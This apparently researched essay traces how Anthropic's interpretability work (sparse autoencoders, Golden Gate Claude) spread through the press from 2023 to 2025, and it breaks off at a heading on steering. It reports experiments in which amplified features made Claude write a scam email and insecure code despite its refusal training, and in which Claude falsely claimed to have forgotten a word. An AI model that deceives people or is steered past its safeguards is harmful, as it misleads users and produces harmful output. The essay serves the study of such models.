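# How publicity raised the profile of mechanistic interpretability, 2023 to 2025

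## What interpretability researchers study, and how an effect of publicity could be recognised

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers record the numbers inside a model as it runs and try to work out what they represent and how they combine to produce an answer. Between October 2023 and April 2025, Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, released several papers, a public demonstration and an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. These reached an audience well outside the field. The field grew in those years, but so did nearly everything else connected with AI, so it is hard to say how much of the growth the publicity caused.

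### Why a language model is a black box

Programmers write the instructions that ordinary software follows, but engineers train a language model, which is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. At each step of training, an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of parameters so that the model gets slightly better at its task. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei borrows a saying from his co-founder Chris Olah, that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* explains that engineers know exactly what calculation each part of the network performs, but not why all those calculations together produce the behaviour they see. Olson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* that, in September 2026, Amodei still said researchers understand "a tiny fraction" of a model's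 workings.

The single neuron is a natural place to start. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one output of one of the network's linear steps, and its activation as the value of that output for a given input. The activations of *d* neurons form a point in a *d*-dimensional space, called the activation space. If every neuron were monosemantic, meaning it responded to only one concept, a researcher could interpret the model by labelling its neurons one at a time.

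Some neurons respond to one kind of thing. Early work on image models found a "car detector" that drew on wheel detectors in earlier layers. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website), so a researcher learns very little from seeing it activate.

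### Features and superposition

Researchers therefore look at directions in activation space as well as at neurons. A feature is a direction, or particular mixture of neurons, that corresponds to a concept people can recognise. Older evidence for this idea comes from systems that represent words as lists of numbers, where taking the list for "king", subtracting the list for "man" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen".

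The usual explanation for why a network spreads a concept over many neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) worked out in detail. According to this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *d*. The overlap causes interference, since activity along one direction looks like faint activity along its neighbours. This interference is tolerable if the features are sparse, so that any given input involves only a few of them (most sentences, for example, have nothing to do with Korean).

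Two neurons and three features are enough to see the mechanism. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use colours and give them these directions, 120 degrees apart:

- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue: (−1/2, −√3/2)

All three use the first neuron, so it is polysemantic. A colour can be read back by multiplying each activation by the matching coordinate of that colour's direction and adding up the results. A negative sum then becomes zero, through an operation called ReLU that is standard in neural networks.

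| Colours present, each at strength 1 | Activations of the two neurons | Readings for red, green, blue | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| red and green | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one colour present, the reading is exact. With two colours, it identifies the right pair at half strength. With all three, the directions cancel and leave the same activations as no colour. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no method of reading the activations could tell these last two cases apart.

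Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements on its own. They gave small networks five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. They thought it very unclear how far this carries over to real networks. A polysemantic neuron also does not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues give a simple counterexample in which two perpendicular features, one per neuron, are rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the features do not overlap.

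Bricken and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tried to build models free of superposition. They illustrated it with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features, each of which predicts a different next word. The average prediction error (in the units used for training) is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature, but about 0.7 if it fires for either of two. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron, which fires for two features. The team gave up designing readable models and concentrated on extracting features from trained ones.

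### How a sparse autoencoder works

They used a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the following version of the procedure.

1. Run the language model over a large body of text and record its activations at one chosen layer. Each record is a list of numbers, *x*.
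2. The encoder computes a strength for every candidate feature: fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ). Here eᵢ is a learned list of weights and bᵢ a learned constant. There are usually many more candidates than neurons; Bricken and colleagues went as high as 131,072 for a layer of 512.
3. The decoder tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths: x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ. Each dᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and c is another learned constant.
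4. Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the loss small, averaged over the records: loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce it by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match, without becoming any sparser.

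The weight λ sets the balance between the two parts. Raising it leaves fewer active features, which makes the copy easier to read but less faithful. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that in a one-layer language model, about 100 features were active at a time at λ = 2, with a normalised reconstruction error of 3%. At λ = 5 there were 39 active features and the error was 7%, and at λ = 10 there were 20 and the error was 13%. The right value of λ can't be derived mathematically, and Templeton and colleagues call the loss only a useful proxy for their goal of finding features that people can interpret.

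The loss used to train an autoencoder does not measure whether its features are meaningful. People, or another AI model, name a feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most, and a convincing name does not show that the network uses the feature. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders whose directions hardly moved from their random starting positions scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Interventions are a stronger check. In steering, a researcher raises or lowers a feature while the model runs and watches whether the behaviour changes as the name would predict. Researchers also look for circuits, which are groups of connected features that together carry out a step of the computation.

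### The publicity episodes

Research on features, steering and circuits reached the public at different times. The 2023 paper on features is dated 4 October, and the announcement that brought it to general readers, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), came a day later. The steering demonstration described in Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* began on 23 May 2024, according to the *Timeline of Claude*. Willison asked it for pelican names the next day (*Golden Gate Claude*, 2024). Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) brought the circuit results to the public. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, dates Amodei's essay to 24 April.

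| Date | Episode | What Anthropic released |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 2023 | *Towards Monosemanticity* | A paper on single-meaning features in a very small language model |
| 21 May 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity* | A paper applying the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet |
| 23 May 2024 | Golden Gate Claude | A 24-hour public demonstration of steering |
| 27 March 2025 | *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* | Two papers on circuits, with a summary for general readers |
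| 24 April 2025 | *The Urgency of Interpretability* | Amodei's essay, which called for more work on the subject |

The demonstration and the essay are the closest to pure publicity, since neither reported new research. But the demonstration came two days after a major paper and the essay came four weeks after one, so dates alone will rarely show whether the publicity or the research drew the attention.

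### Three tests for an effect

To pass the timing test, a change must come after the episode, and after a believable delay. A company may take months to fill a post and a research group longer to finish a paper, so a jump in publications a week after Golden Gate Claude would have some other cause. The change must also depart from the earlier trend. Anthropic described the field as "growing quite quickly" in April 2024, a month before the demonstration, so a headcount that kept rising at the same pace through that summer would not be evidence that the demonstration had an effect. The remark does not rule out an effect from the October 2023 paper, which was six months old by then.

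One test for an effect of publicity is whether interpretability grew faster than similar areas that did not get the same attention, such as other branches of AI safety or machine learning as a whole. Suppose the yearly number of interpretability papers rose from 100 to 300 while a neighbouring field went from 100 to 200. At the neighbour's growth rate, interpretability would have reached only 200 papers. Only the other 100 need a special explanation, and publicity is one of several candidates. This comparison could also understate the effect of publicity, because press coverage of one kind of safety research may send students and money to the others.

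The testimony test is whether the people involved name the episode as a reason. Investors, new recruits and civil servants can explain their reasons directly, which counts can't show. But people tidy up their motives in hindsight, and some have an interest in the story they tell. A doctoral student who took up sparse autoencoders after reading *Towards Monosemanticity* was following the literature, so one who first heard of the field through a chatbot that kept bringing up a bridge is much better evidence for publicity. If people don't mention the episode, that is only weak evidence that it had no influence, especially in policy documents, whose drafters seldom list what prompted them.

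If a change began before an episode of publicity, the publicity cannot have caused it. If the change came afterwards, the timing alone is weak evidence of an effect, because so much else was rising in these years. The case becomes persuasive only when the comparison and the testimony also support it.

### Rival explanations

The research results themselves are the alternative explanation that is hardest to rule out. Sparse autoencoders gave newcomers a method that seemed to work and a long list of open problems, and Amodei argued in his essay that the circuit results had "opened up many directions in parallel". Those opportunities would have drawn researchers in without any press coverage. The comparison test can't separate the two effects, because good results and good press both increase interest in interpretability but not in neighbouring fields, so the main way to distinguish them is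 testimony.

The boom that followed ChatGPT is easier to account for. OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, eleven months before the first episode, and almost every part of AI then attracted much more money and many more students. Comparing interpretability with a sensible choice of other AI fields should therefore correct for most of the boom's effect.

Company growth matters most for Anthropic, the source of every episode in the table. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company invested in mechanistic interpretability very early, when the work had no commercial value. By December 2025, Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, described it as a $183 billion startup. A company that had believed in the subject from the start and could now afford a bigger team would probably have hired one even without the publicity. The fair comparison is therefore with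 Anthropic's other research teams. Counts made after 2025 need even more care, because by then the labs had more pressing motives than reputation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that every frontier lab now has a team working out what its own AI is doing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, attributes the Anthropic team's recent change of direction partly to the need to investigate real cases of misbehaviour by AI systems.

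The number of newcomers that training programmes, such as courses and mentoring schemes, can bring into safety research depends on how many mentors and how much money they have. If publicity doubled the number of applicants but the number of places stayed the same, the number of graduates would not change. Where a programme publishes its application numbers, they are a better measure of publicity's effect than graduate numbers.

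AI writing and coding tools reduce the work needed to produce a paper. This inflates publication counts, mostly towards the end of the period, but does not directly affect headcounts or investments. Dividing publication counts by the growth of machine learning papers in general removes part of the distortion. It may not remove all of it, since many interpretability projects need little computing power and a single author with good tools can finish one quickly.

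## The October 2023 paper on single-meaning features and its press

Anthropic's October 2023 paper followed an earlier, less successful attempt at the same problem. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published that May, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, to describe every neuron in the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation, for example that the neuron fires on references to films and entertainment. It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on a set of texts, and the researchers scored each explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activations. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

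In a blog post of the same title, OpenAI admitted that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". One possible reason it gave was that many neurons are polysemantic. The trade press also reported the method's limits. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI is using GPT-4 to explain the behavior of large language models* (2023) included the figure of about 1,000 neurons and the researchers' warning that even a high-scoring explanation only describes a correlation. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* noted that people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 and that the method worked less well on larger models.

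### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

Bricken and colleagues also used one model to explain another, but they applied it to features as well as neurons. They studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, a simplified version of the design behind most language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion records of that layer's activations and focused on one with 4,096 candidate features, eight for each neuron.

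In its plain-language summary, Anthropic said the researchers had decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. That figure includes all 4,096 candidates, of which 168 never activated in 100 million examples and another 292 activated on fewer than one in a million. The researchers excluded both groups from their analysis, which left 3,636 features.

In such a small model, a feature's effect on the next word is close to linear, so the researchers could calculate which words each feature makes more likely and compare these with the texts that activate it. The autoencoder is not trained on those effects, so agreement between the two is good evidence that the network uses the feature. The researchers acknowledged that the model's simplicity also makes their results less likely to hold in models with more layers.

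One of the paper's examples is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data, but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. That share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when it is strongly active. The feature does not activate on some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", which activates a different feature. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed strength, the model continued in Arabic script.

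No single neuron is equivalent to this feature. The closest one responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of what activates it. The researchers then trained a second model on the same data from a different random starting point and found a feature in it whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the original feature's. Across features, the median correlation with the closest match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

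### How people and Claude rated the features

The researchers said they had picked the Arabic feature and a few others because those features are easy to check by computer, so these examples are weak evidence about the typical feature. To assess typical features, Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored the interpretability of a sample of features and neurons blind. Many neurons seem to have one meaning if a rater looks only at their strongest activations, so he scored examples from the whole range of strengths, in 412 groups drawn from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

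Ratings from a single person who helped write the paper are weak evidence, even when blinded, so the automated tests matter more. The researchers adapted OpenAI's procedure and had Claude write the explanations. Claude predicted the activations of features much better than those of neurons. In a further test, Claude used an explanation to judge which words a feature or neuron should make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

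The researchers also checked whether the autoencoder was only picking up patterns in the text. They shuffled the trained model's weights, which destroys whatever it has learned, and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The richer features must therefore come from what the original model had learned.

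To measure how much of the layer the features capture, the researchers replaced its activations with the autoencoder's copy and checked how much worse the model's predictions became. The predictions worsened by 21% as much as they did when the researchers removed the layer's contribution altogether, so the features recovered 79% of the layer's benefit. The largest autoencoder recovered 94.5%. The researchers advised taking these figures with "a significant grain of salt", partly because each further gain may need many more features, and partly because some features may not be fully monosemantic.

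The number of features also depends on the size of the autoencoder. With 512 candidate features, the researchers found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 they found three. One responded mostly to letters, another to digits, and the third to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, though the third puzzled the researchers at first. With 16,384 they found many more. They called this feature splitting, and suspected that there may be no single correct number of features to find.

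### What remained unknown

The biggest open question was whether the method would work on large models. Bricken and colleagues were "quite hopeful" and had encouraging early results, but they gave an example of how much computation it could take. If a layer has 10,000 neurons and the autoencoder has 100 candidate features for each, there are a million candidates in all. The encoder and the decoder each need 10,000 weights per candidate, which makes about 20 billion parameters for one layer. Many features are also rare, so the autoencoder might have to be trained on a substantial fraction of the large model's training text. They thought training it could take even more computation than training the model itself.

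The researchers also had no reliable way to tell good features from bad ones, and said they were to some extent "wandering in the dark". They had looked for a single number to measure success but found nothing satisfactory. Even with a complete list of features, they would still have to turn millions of small facts into an understanding of the whole model. They suggested handing that work to AI, but added that this "may not be fully satisfying".

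Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment, and one of them, Neel Nanda, repeated the experiment on a different one-layer model. The core results seemed to hold, and many of the features were interpretable. But more than half of the features activated very rarely, and nearly all of these detected the same direction, which Nanda could not interpret.

### What the popular accounts kept

Anthropic's summary was accurate about the size of the model and named scaling up as the next challenge. It was bolder than the paper in saying that, for the first time, the company felt the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". The paper also predicted that much of the remaining work would be engineering, but its list of open problems included scientific ones, such as how to recognise a good feature. The summary mentioned "a blinded human evaluator" without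 saying that the evaluator was one of the paper's authors.

On 8 October Willison, a programmer and blogger, linked to the summary and wrote that Anthropic "appear to have made a major breakthrough". The rest of his note was a quotation, and its only remaining caveat was the phrase "small transformer models". He had been much more restrained in May, when he called OpenAI's study a "fascinating interactive paper" (Willison, 2023). On 9 October the newsletter Last Week in AI (2023) made Anthropic's paper its top story, under a headline about making language models interpretable.

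The most thorough popular account was the blogger Scott Alexander's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, published on Astral Codex Ten a month after the paper. Alexander opens by saying, half in jest, that Anthropic claims to have looked inside an AI and "seen its soul". His main example is a feature for God, which makes the model more likely to continue with "bless", "forbid", "damn" or "-zilla". The neuron that contributes most to this feature seems to respond mainly to accented, non-English text. Alexander suggests that a larger set of features would separate the God of religion from the "God" in "Godzilla".

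Despite that opening, Alexander kept more of the caveats than anyone else. His explainer quotes the paper's whole paragraph on the cost of scaling. He adds his own concern that if people need one AI to interpret another, the interpreter might be the one plotting against them. But the explainer wrongly gives 412 as the number of neurons and features that people graded, when it was the number of groups of examples.

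| Caveat in the paper | Anthropic's summary | Willison's note | Astral Codex Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model was small | Kept | Kept, in a quotation | Kept |
| Scaling up could be extremely expensive | Left out | Left out | Kept |
| Finding features is only a first step | Left out | Left out | Kept |
| The human rater was one of the authors | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| The features recovered 79% of the layer's benefit | Left out | Left out | Left out |

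All three accounts got the central result right, but readers learned little about how strong the evidence was. Coverage of OpenAI's study had explained this better, probably because OpenAI put the disappointing numbers in its own short post, where reporters would easily see them. Anthropic left most of its reservations in a very long technical paper, and Alexander was the only one of these writers to report many of them.

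### Who heard about it

These pieces seem to have no public audience figures, so the best guide to their reach is where they appeared. Willison writes largely for programmers, and Last Week in AI is for people who already follow the subject. Alexander's blog has a broader readership, but its readers have a long-standing interest in AI safety.

The paper's most likely route to the general public was Hard Fork, a technology podcast. The New York Times' *Peering Into A.I.'s Black Box* (2023), the episode of 20 October, lasted 64 minutes and had three segments. One covered three ways researchers were trying to open the black box, and the others covered an investor's manifesto and an ancient scroll. The episode's description does not name the three approaches. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a project that grades AI companies on how much they disclose about their models,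 lists the episode among its press coverage, so the index was probably one of them. If Anthropic's paper was another, an even split of the time between segments and approaches would have given it about seven minutes. The only guest was Brent Seales, a computer scientist who discussed the scroll.

Stanford's list includes articles in The Atlantic, Bloomberg, Fortune and Reuters, so general newspapers and magazines were evidently willing to write about the secrecy of AI companies at the time. Nearly all the known coverage of Anthropic's paper, by contrast, is in blogs and newsletters. The following year, after the Golden Gate Claude demonstration, The New York Times had Josh Batson, one of the paper's authors, as a guest on the same podcast. The paper's initial publicity therefore reached mostly technical and safety-minded readers, and it can't explain much of any change in what the wider public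 knew.

Its effect on researchers is harder to separate from the effect of the work itself, because an independent team had just finished a very similar study, later published as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). A member of that team described many similarities between the two studies in a post titled *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Bricken and colleagues credited the team with focusing on sparse autoencoders in its earlier reports, while Anthropic was still weighing several approaches, and noted that it had found interpretable features in a six-layer model. Yet Willison did not mention this work, and Alexander's explainer includes it only in a quotation from Anthropic's paper. Researchers who took up sparse autoencoders that winter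 could have done so without Anthropic's publicity, since the method was already spreading.

Even a small audience can affect hiring if it includes the right people. Alexander ended by telling readers who had understood everything that the alignment teams at Anthropic and OpenAI were hiring. He suggested that those who wanted to learn more consider training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors.

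## Golden Gate Claude and the coverage of May 2024

Bricken and colleagues had found readable features in a toy model and left open whether the method would work on a large one. On 21 May 2024 Templeton and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, reported millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Two days later Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Sonnet with one of those features, for the Golden Gate Bridge, held at a very high value.

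### Three autoencoders for one layer

The researchers studied the same model that customers were using, but kept its size secret for safety and competitive reasons. They recorded activations halfway through the model, in the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than the layers of neurons, so an autoencoder for it takes less compute to train. They also expected the middle of the model to contain its more abstract concepts.

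Anthropic's researchers trained autoencoders of three sizes, all with a sparsity weight of λ = 5. They worked out how long to train the largest by extrapolating from runs that used less compute.

| Candidate features | Share that never activated in 10 million tokens | Working features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

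On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. The activations rebuilt from these features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's real activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

### People, places and programming errors

Many features matched people or places, such as Richard Feynman or Rwanda. Some activated on text in different languages, and some also on pictures, although the researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text.

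The researchers quite thoroughly tested one of the more abstract features, which responded to errors in code. It activated on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python, on similar bugs in two other programming languages, and on a division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers raised the feature's activation on correct code, the model produced an error message that the code would not have caused. When they pushed the activation far below zero on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug.

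Because these examples were selected, the researchers also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. They reused the automated test from the 2023 paper with a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, which again did significantly better on the features. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so a neuron-by-neuron search would have missed what the autoencoder found. However, the researchers had no rigorous way to measure whether a feature activates every time its concept appears.

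In one experiment, the researchers studied features as steps in a calculation. They asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched off the active features one at a time to see which mattered for the answer, Sacramento. The five with the largest effects were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on that sentence, so it would have been easy to miss in a list ranked by activation. They called the example "somewhat cherry-picked", and the same method gave less clear results on some other prompts.

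### The safety-related features

The paper connects its findings to safety through features for concepts such as insecure code, scam emails, flattery, secrecy and biological weapons. Steering with these features had the effects their names suggest. When the insecure-code feature was set to five times its normal maximum, the model wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. When the scam-email feature was raised, the model wrote a scam email, which its training normally makes it refuse to do.

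One experiment steered the model toward honesty. The researchers told the model to forget a word, which a language model cannot do within a conversation, and it claimed to have done so. When they raised a feature for inner conflict to twice its maximum just before the answer, the model gave the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

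Templeton and colleagues drew modest conclusions. They were not surprised that such features existed, since the training text contains many examples of betrayal and flattery, and they pointed out that a model can represent lying without lying. They also said they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety, only that many seemed plausibly useful. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, nevertheless accused the company of safety washing, meaning that it had presented the work as a bigger contribution to safety than it had shown.

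### The cost of finding every feature

Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but even the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in text. The researchers estimated that an autoencoder would need about a billion working features to have one for a concept found once in a billion tokens.

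The compute needed to train such an autoencoder follows from two of their observations. Training compute is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the amount of training data. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the data has to grow in proportion to the number of features, so the compute grows with the square of that number. Going from 12 million working features to a billion, an increase of about 83 times, would take nearly 7,000 times as much compute for a single layer.

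Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a complete set of features. Finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more computation than training Claude had, which they said "won't be tenable" without far more efficient algorithms. They also suspected that large models spread some features over several layers, in which case an autoencoder trained on one layer captures only part of them. In the abstract of the arXiv version, posted in May 2026, they name two significant limitations: the features are incomplete, and there is no rigorous way to check whether they faithfully capture the model's computations.

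### How the bridge demonstration worked

The bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest autoencoder. Steering with it takes four steps.

1. Find the feature. The researchers gave the model the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" and looked at which features were most active on the last word. The bridge feature came first, ahead of features for the word "bridge" in several languages and for landmarks in general. It was also the most active feature on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages.
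2. Choose a value, α, at which to hold the feature. In the paper α is ten times the highest activation the feature reached on the autoencoder's training data.
3. Write the change back into the model. The autoencoder splits the real activations into a part it can rebuild and an error it can't. The researchers replaced the feature's strength in the first part with α and left the error alone. The new activations are x′ = x + (α − f(x)) d, where f(x) is the feature's natural strength and d is its direction.
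4. Run the rest of the model on x′ and read the answer. The edit applies to every token of the conversation, including the ones the model has just written.

In a conversation about pretzels, f(x) is zero or close to it, so the edit adds the full α × d. The later layers then receive a signal for the bridge ten times stronger than any in the training data. The researchers usually had to go beyond the natural range to get interesting behaviour. They suspected this was because they were changing one feature when several related ones would normally be active together. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model typically broke down and might repeat a single token forever. Anthropic did not say which value it chose for the public version.

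The model's answers were memorable. When researchers asked about its physical form, its reply began "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", according to Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the demonstration that the model would recommend spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Willison asked for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, and the recipe he got called for bridge bricks and a gallon of seawater. The next day, the GitHub user riceissa (2024) saved a conversation, *golden gate claude, round 1*, that opens with the model welcoming its visitor to the bridge.

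Anthropic contrasted steering with two more familiar ways of changing a chatbot. A system prompt adds text that the model reads along with the user's question. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which permanently changes its parameters. Steering changes the model's activations while it runs and leaves the text and parameters as they are, so an engineer can undo it by stopping the edit.

The experiment is good evidence that the feature can cause the behavior its name suggests, because Sonnet's answers changed accordingly when the researchers activated it in conversations where it would normally be inactive. It is weaker evidence about how Sonnet normally works, because the model never reaches such an extreme state on its own. It also reveals little about the roughly 12 million other features, since the bridge feature was one of four the researchers had picked for being easy to interpret.

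Visitors to the demonstration had to take Anthropic's word for how it had changed Claude, because a system prompt telling Claude to bring up the bridge at every opportunity would have produced similar conversations. The evidence that the feature was real was in the paper, which most visitors had presumably not read.

### Ten days in the press

Most of the well-known coverage came out before the demonstration existed. On 21 May, the day the paper came out, The New York Times published an article that the Malaysian newspaper The Star also ran, under the headline *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious*. Steven Levy wrote about the research in Wired the same day, under the headline "AI Is a Black Box. Anthropic Figured Out a Way to Look Inside", according to DarwinGov's *AI Is Not a Black Box and It's Not Artificial*. TIME published an article with interviews that afternoon, so Anthropic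 had probably briefed some reporters in advance.

*No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work* (Perrigo, 2024), an article in TIME, quoted Chris Olah, who led the research, and Dario Amodei. Amodei said Anthropic was starting to make progress towards an X-ray or MRI of an AI model, "like scanning the brain instead of interviewing someone". Olah said that a real understanding of these systems might let researchers tell safe models from those that only appear safe, but that this would take a lot more progress. He also said interpretability had been "on its own island", with only a distant hope of connecting with AI safety, and he thought that was "no longer true".

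Olah expressed more confidence than the paper, which treats the features' usefulness for safety as still to be established. But Perrigo also reported that the features found so far were nowhere near all of them, that finding the rest would take more computing power than training Claude, and that researchers still had to show whether the safety features could reliably make a model safer. He put the cost of training Claude in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. His statement that suppressing the insecure-code feature made Claude write harmless code is doubtful. In the paper's example, the unmodified model already wrote safe code, and the researchers only amplified the feature.

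Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024), published on 24 May, also covered the cost and the incompleteness. It added that each new model might need its own catalogue of features, and that people with bad intentions could use the same controls to make a model more harmful. It did not mention that nobody had yet shown the features to be useful for safety. Neither article mentioned, as Anthropic's own summary had, that knowing which concepts a model represents does not explain how it uses them.

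The trade press was a little less careful with numbers. VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge* noted that the research was early and limited, but compared the millions of features found with "billions" in the largest models, although Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total. GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* said 10 million had been found, where Anthropic's summary says only "millions". It also repeated MIT professor Jacob Andreas's comment to The New York Times that the development could help in the way that understanding the basics of how people work has helped cure diseases.

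*Researchers Announce Breakthrough in AI Audit Capabilities* (2024), a post on the legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider, called the work an extremely promising step for AI auditing. It suggested that regulators might one day write rules for individual features, and that plaintiffs might argue that a careful developer would have adjusted them. Both ideas assume that engineers can control a feature without disturbing the rest of the model, which later studies tested. A single legal blog is weak evidence of wider interest.

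The demonstration closed after about 24 hours. On 31 May it reached a general audience through The New York Times' podcast Hard Fork, in the episode *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* (2024). Josh Batson explained how the experiment that made Claude "obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge" was, according to the episode's description, "a major breakthrough". The episode lasted 79 minutes and had three segments. If the segments were equally long, interpretability got about 26 minutes, compared with at most seven for the October 2023 paper.

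### Why it travelled further than the 2023 paper

General readers could do little with the 2023 paper, because its evidence for the Arabic feature consisted of percentages and correlations. Visitors to Claude's website could see the bridge feature at work just by clicking a small logo and asking a question, and the result was funny even if they didn't know what a feature was. In October 2023, Willison had mostly quoted Anthropic's summary. This time he ran his own experiments, called the demonstration "absurdly fun and weird" and published the pretzel recipe in full.

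The research had also become more newsworthy, so it is hard to attribute the coverage to the joke alone. Anthropic could now describe its work as the first detailed look inside a modern commercial model, which would probably have interested The New York Times even without the bridge example. Perrigo's article leads with the insecure code and does not mention the bridge experiment. Axios published a day after the demonstration opened, but mentioned the bridge only to explain which features lie near each other. VentureBeat put the bridge in its headline, but it took the example from the paper, two days before anyone outside the company could try the demonstration.

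Measures of reach are scarce, and Anthropic's announcement gives no number of users. The demonstration and the paper's summary were both moderately popular on Hacker News, a forum where programmers vote for links they find interesting. According to Plushcap's *Anthropic on HN* (2024), the demonstration got 169 points and the summary 198, ranking them 12th and 10th among the 36 Anthropic links that got at least 10 points that year. The announcement of the Claude 3 models got 1,016.

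The demonstration seems to have done better in people's memory. When Anthropic published its circuit research the next spring, Willison (2025) introduced it as a follow-up to the work behind "the delightful Golden Gate Claude". Mark Bissell opened a talk for software engineers by introducing mechanistic interpretability and Golden Gate Claude together. The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*, a podcast episode about the interpretability company Goodfire, reminded listeners of the demonstration when it introduced sparse autoencoders. All three were made for people who already follow AI, so they are fair evidence that Golden Gate Claude became the field's standard example, but almost no evidence of what the wider public remembered.

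### Whether steering is precise

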